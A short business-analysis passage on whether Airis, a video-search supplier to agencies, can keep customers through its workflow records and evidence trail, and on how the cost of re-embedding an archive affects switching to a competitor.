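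Airis's workflow may be harder to replace than its model. A general model can describe a van, but an agency also needs to know where the clip came from, who may search it and which analyst confirmed the match. Airis could build up years of these records and corrections inside a customer's system, and a new supplier would have to transfer them without breaking the evidence trail. Customers would then have a reason to stay even if another product had a slightly better model.

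The archive itself offers less protection against competitors. Embeddings from different models are usually not comparable, so an agency that changes suppliers normally has to process all its footage again. If that cost $1 million for the 100,000-hour archive, the agency might keep a mediocre product to avoid the expense, but at $6,000 it could try a competitor's software on the whole archive.
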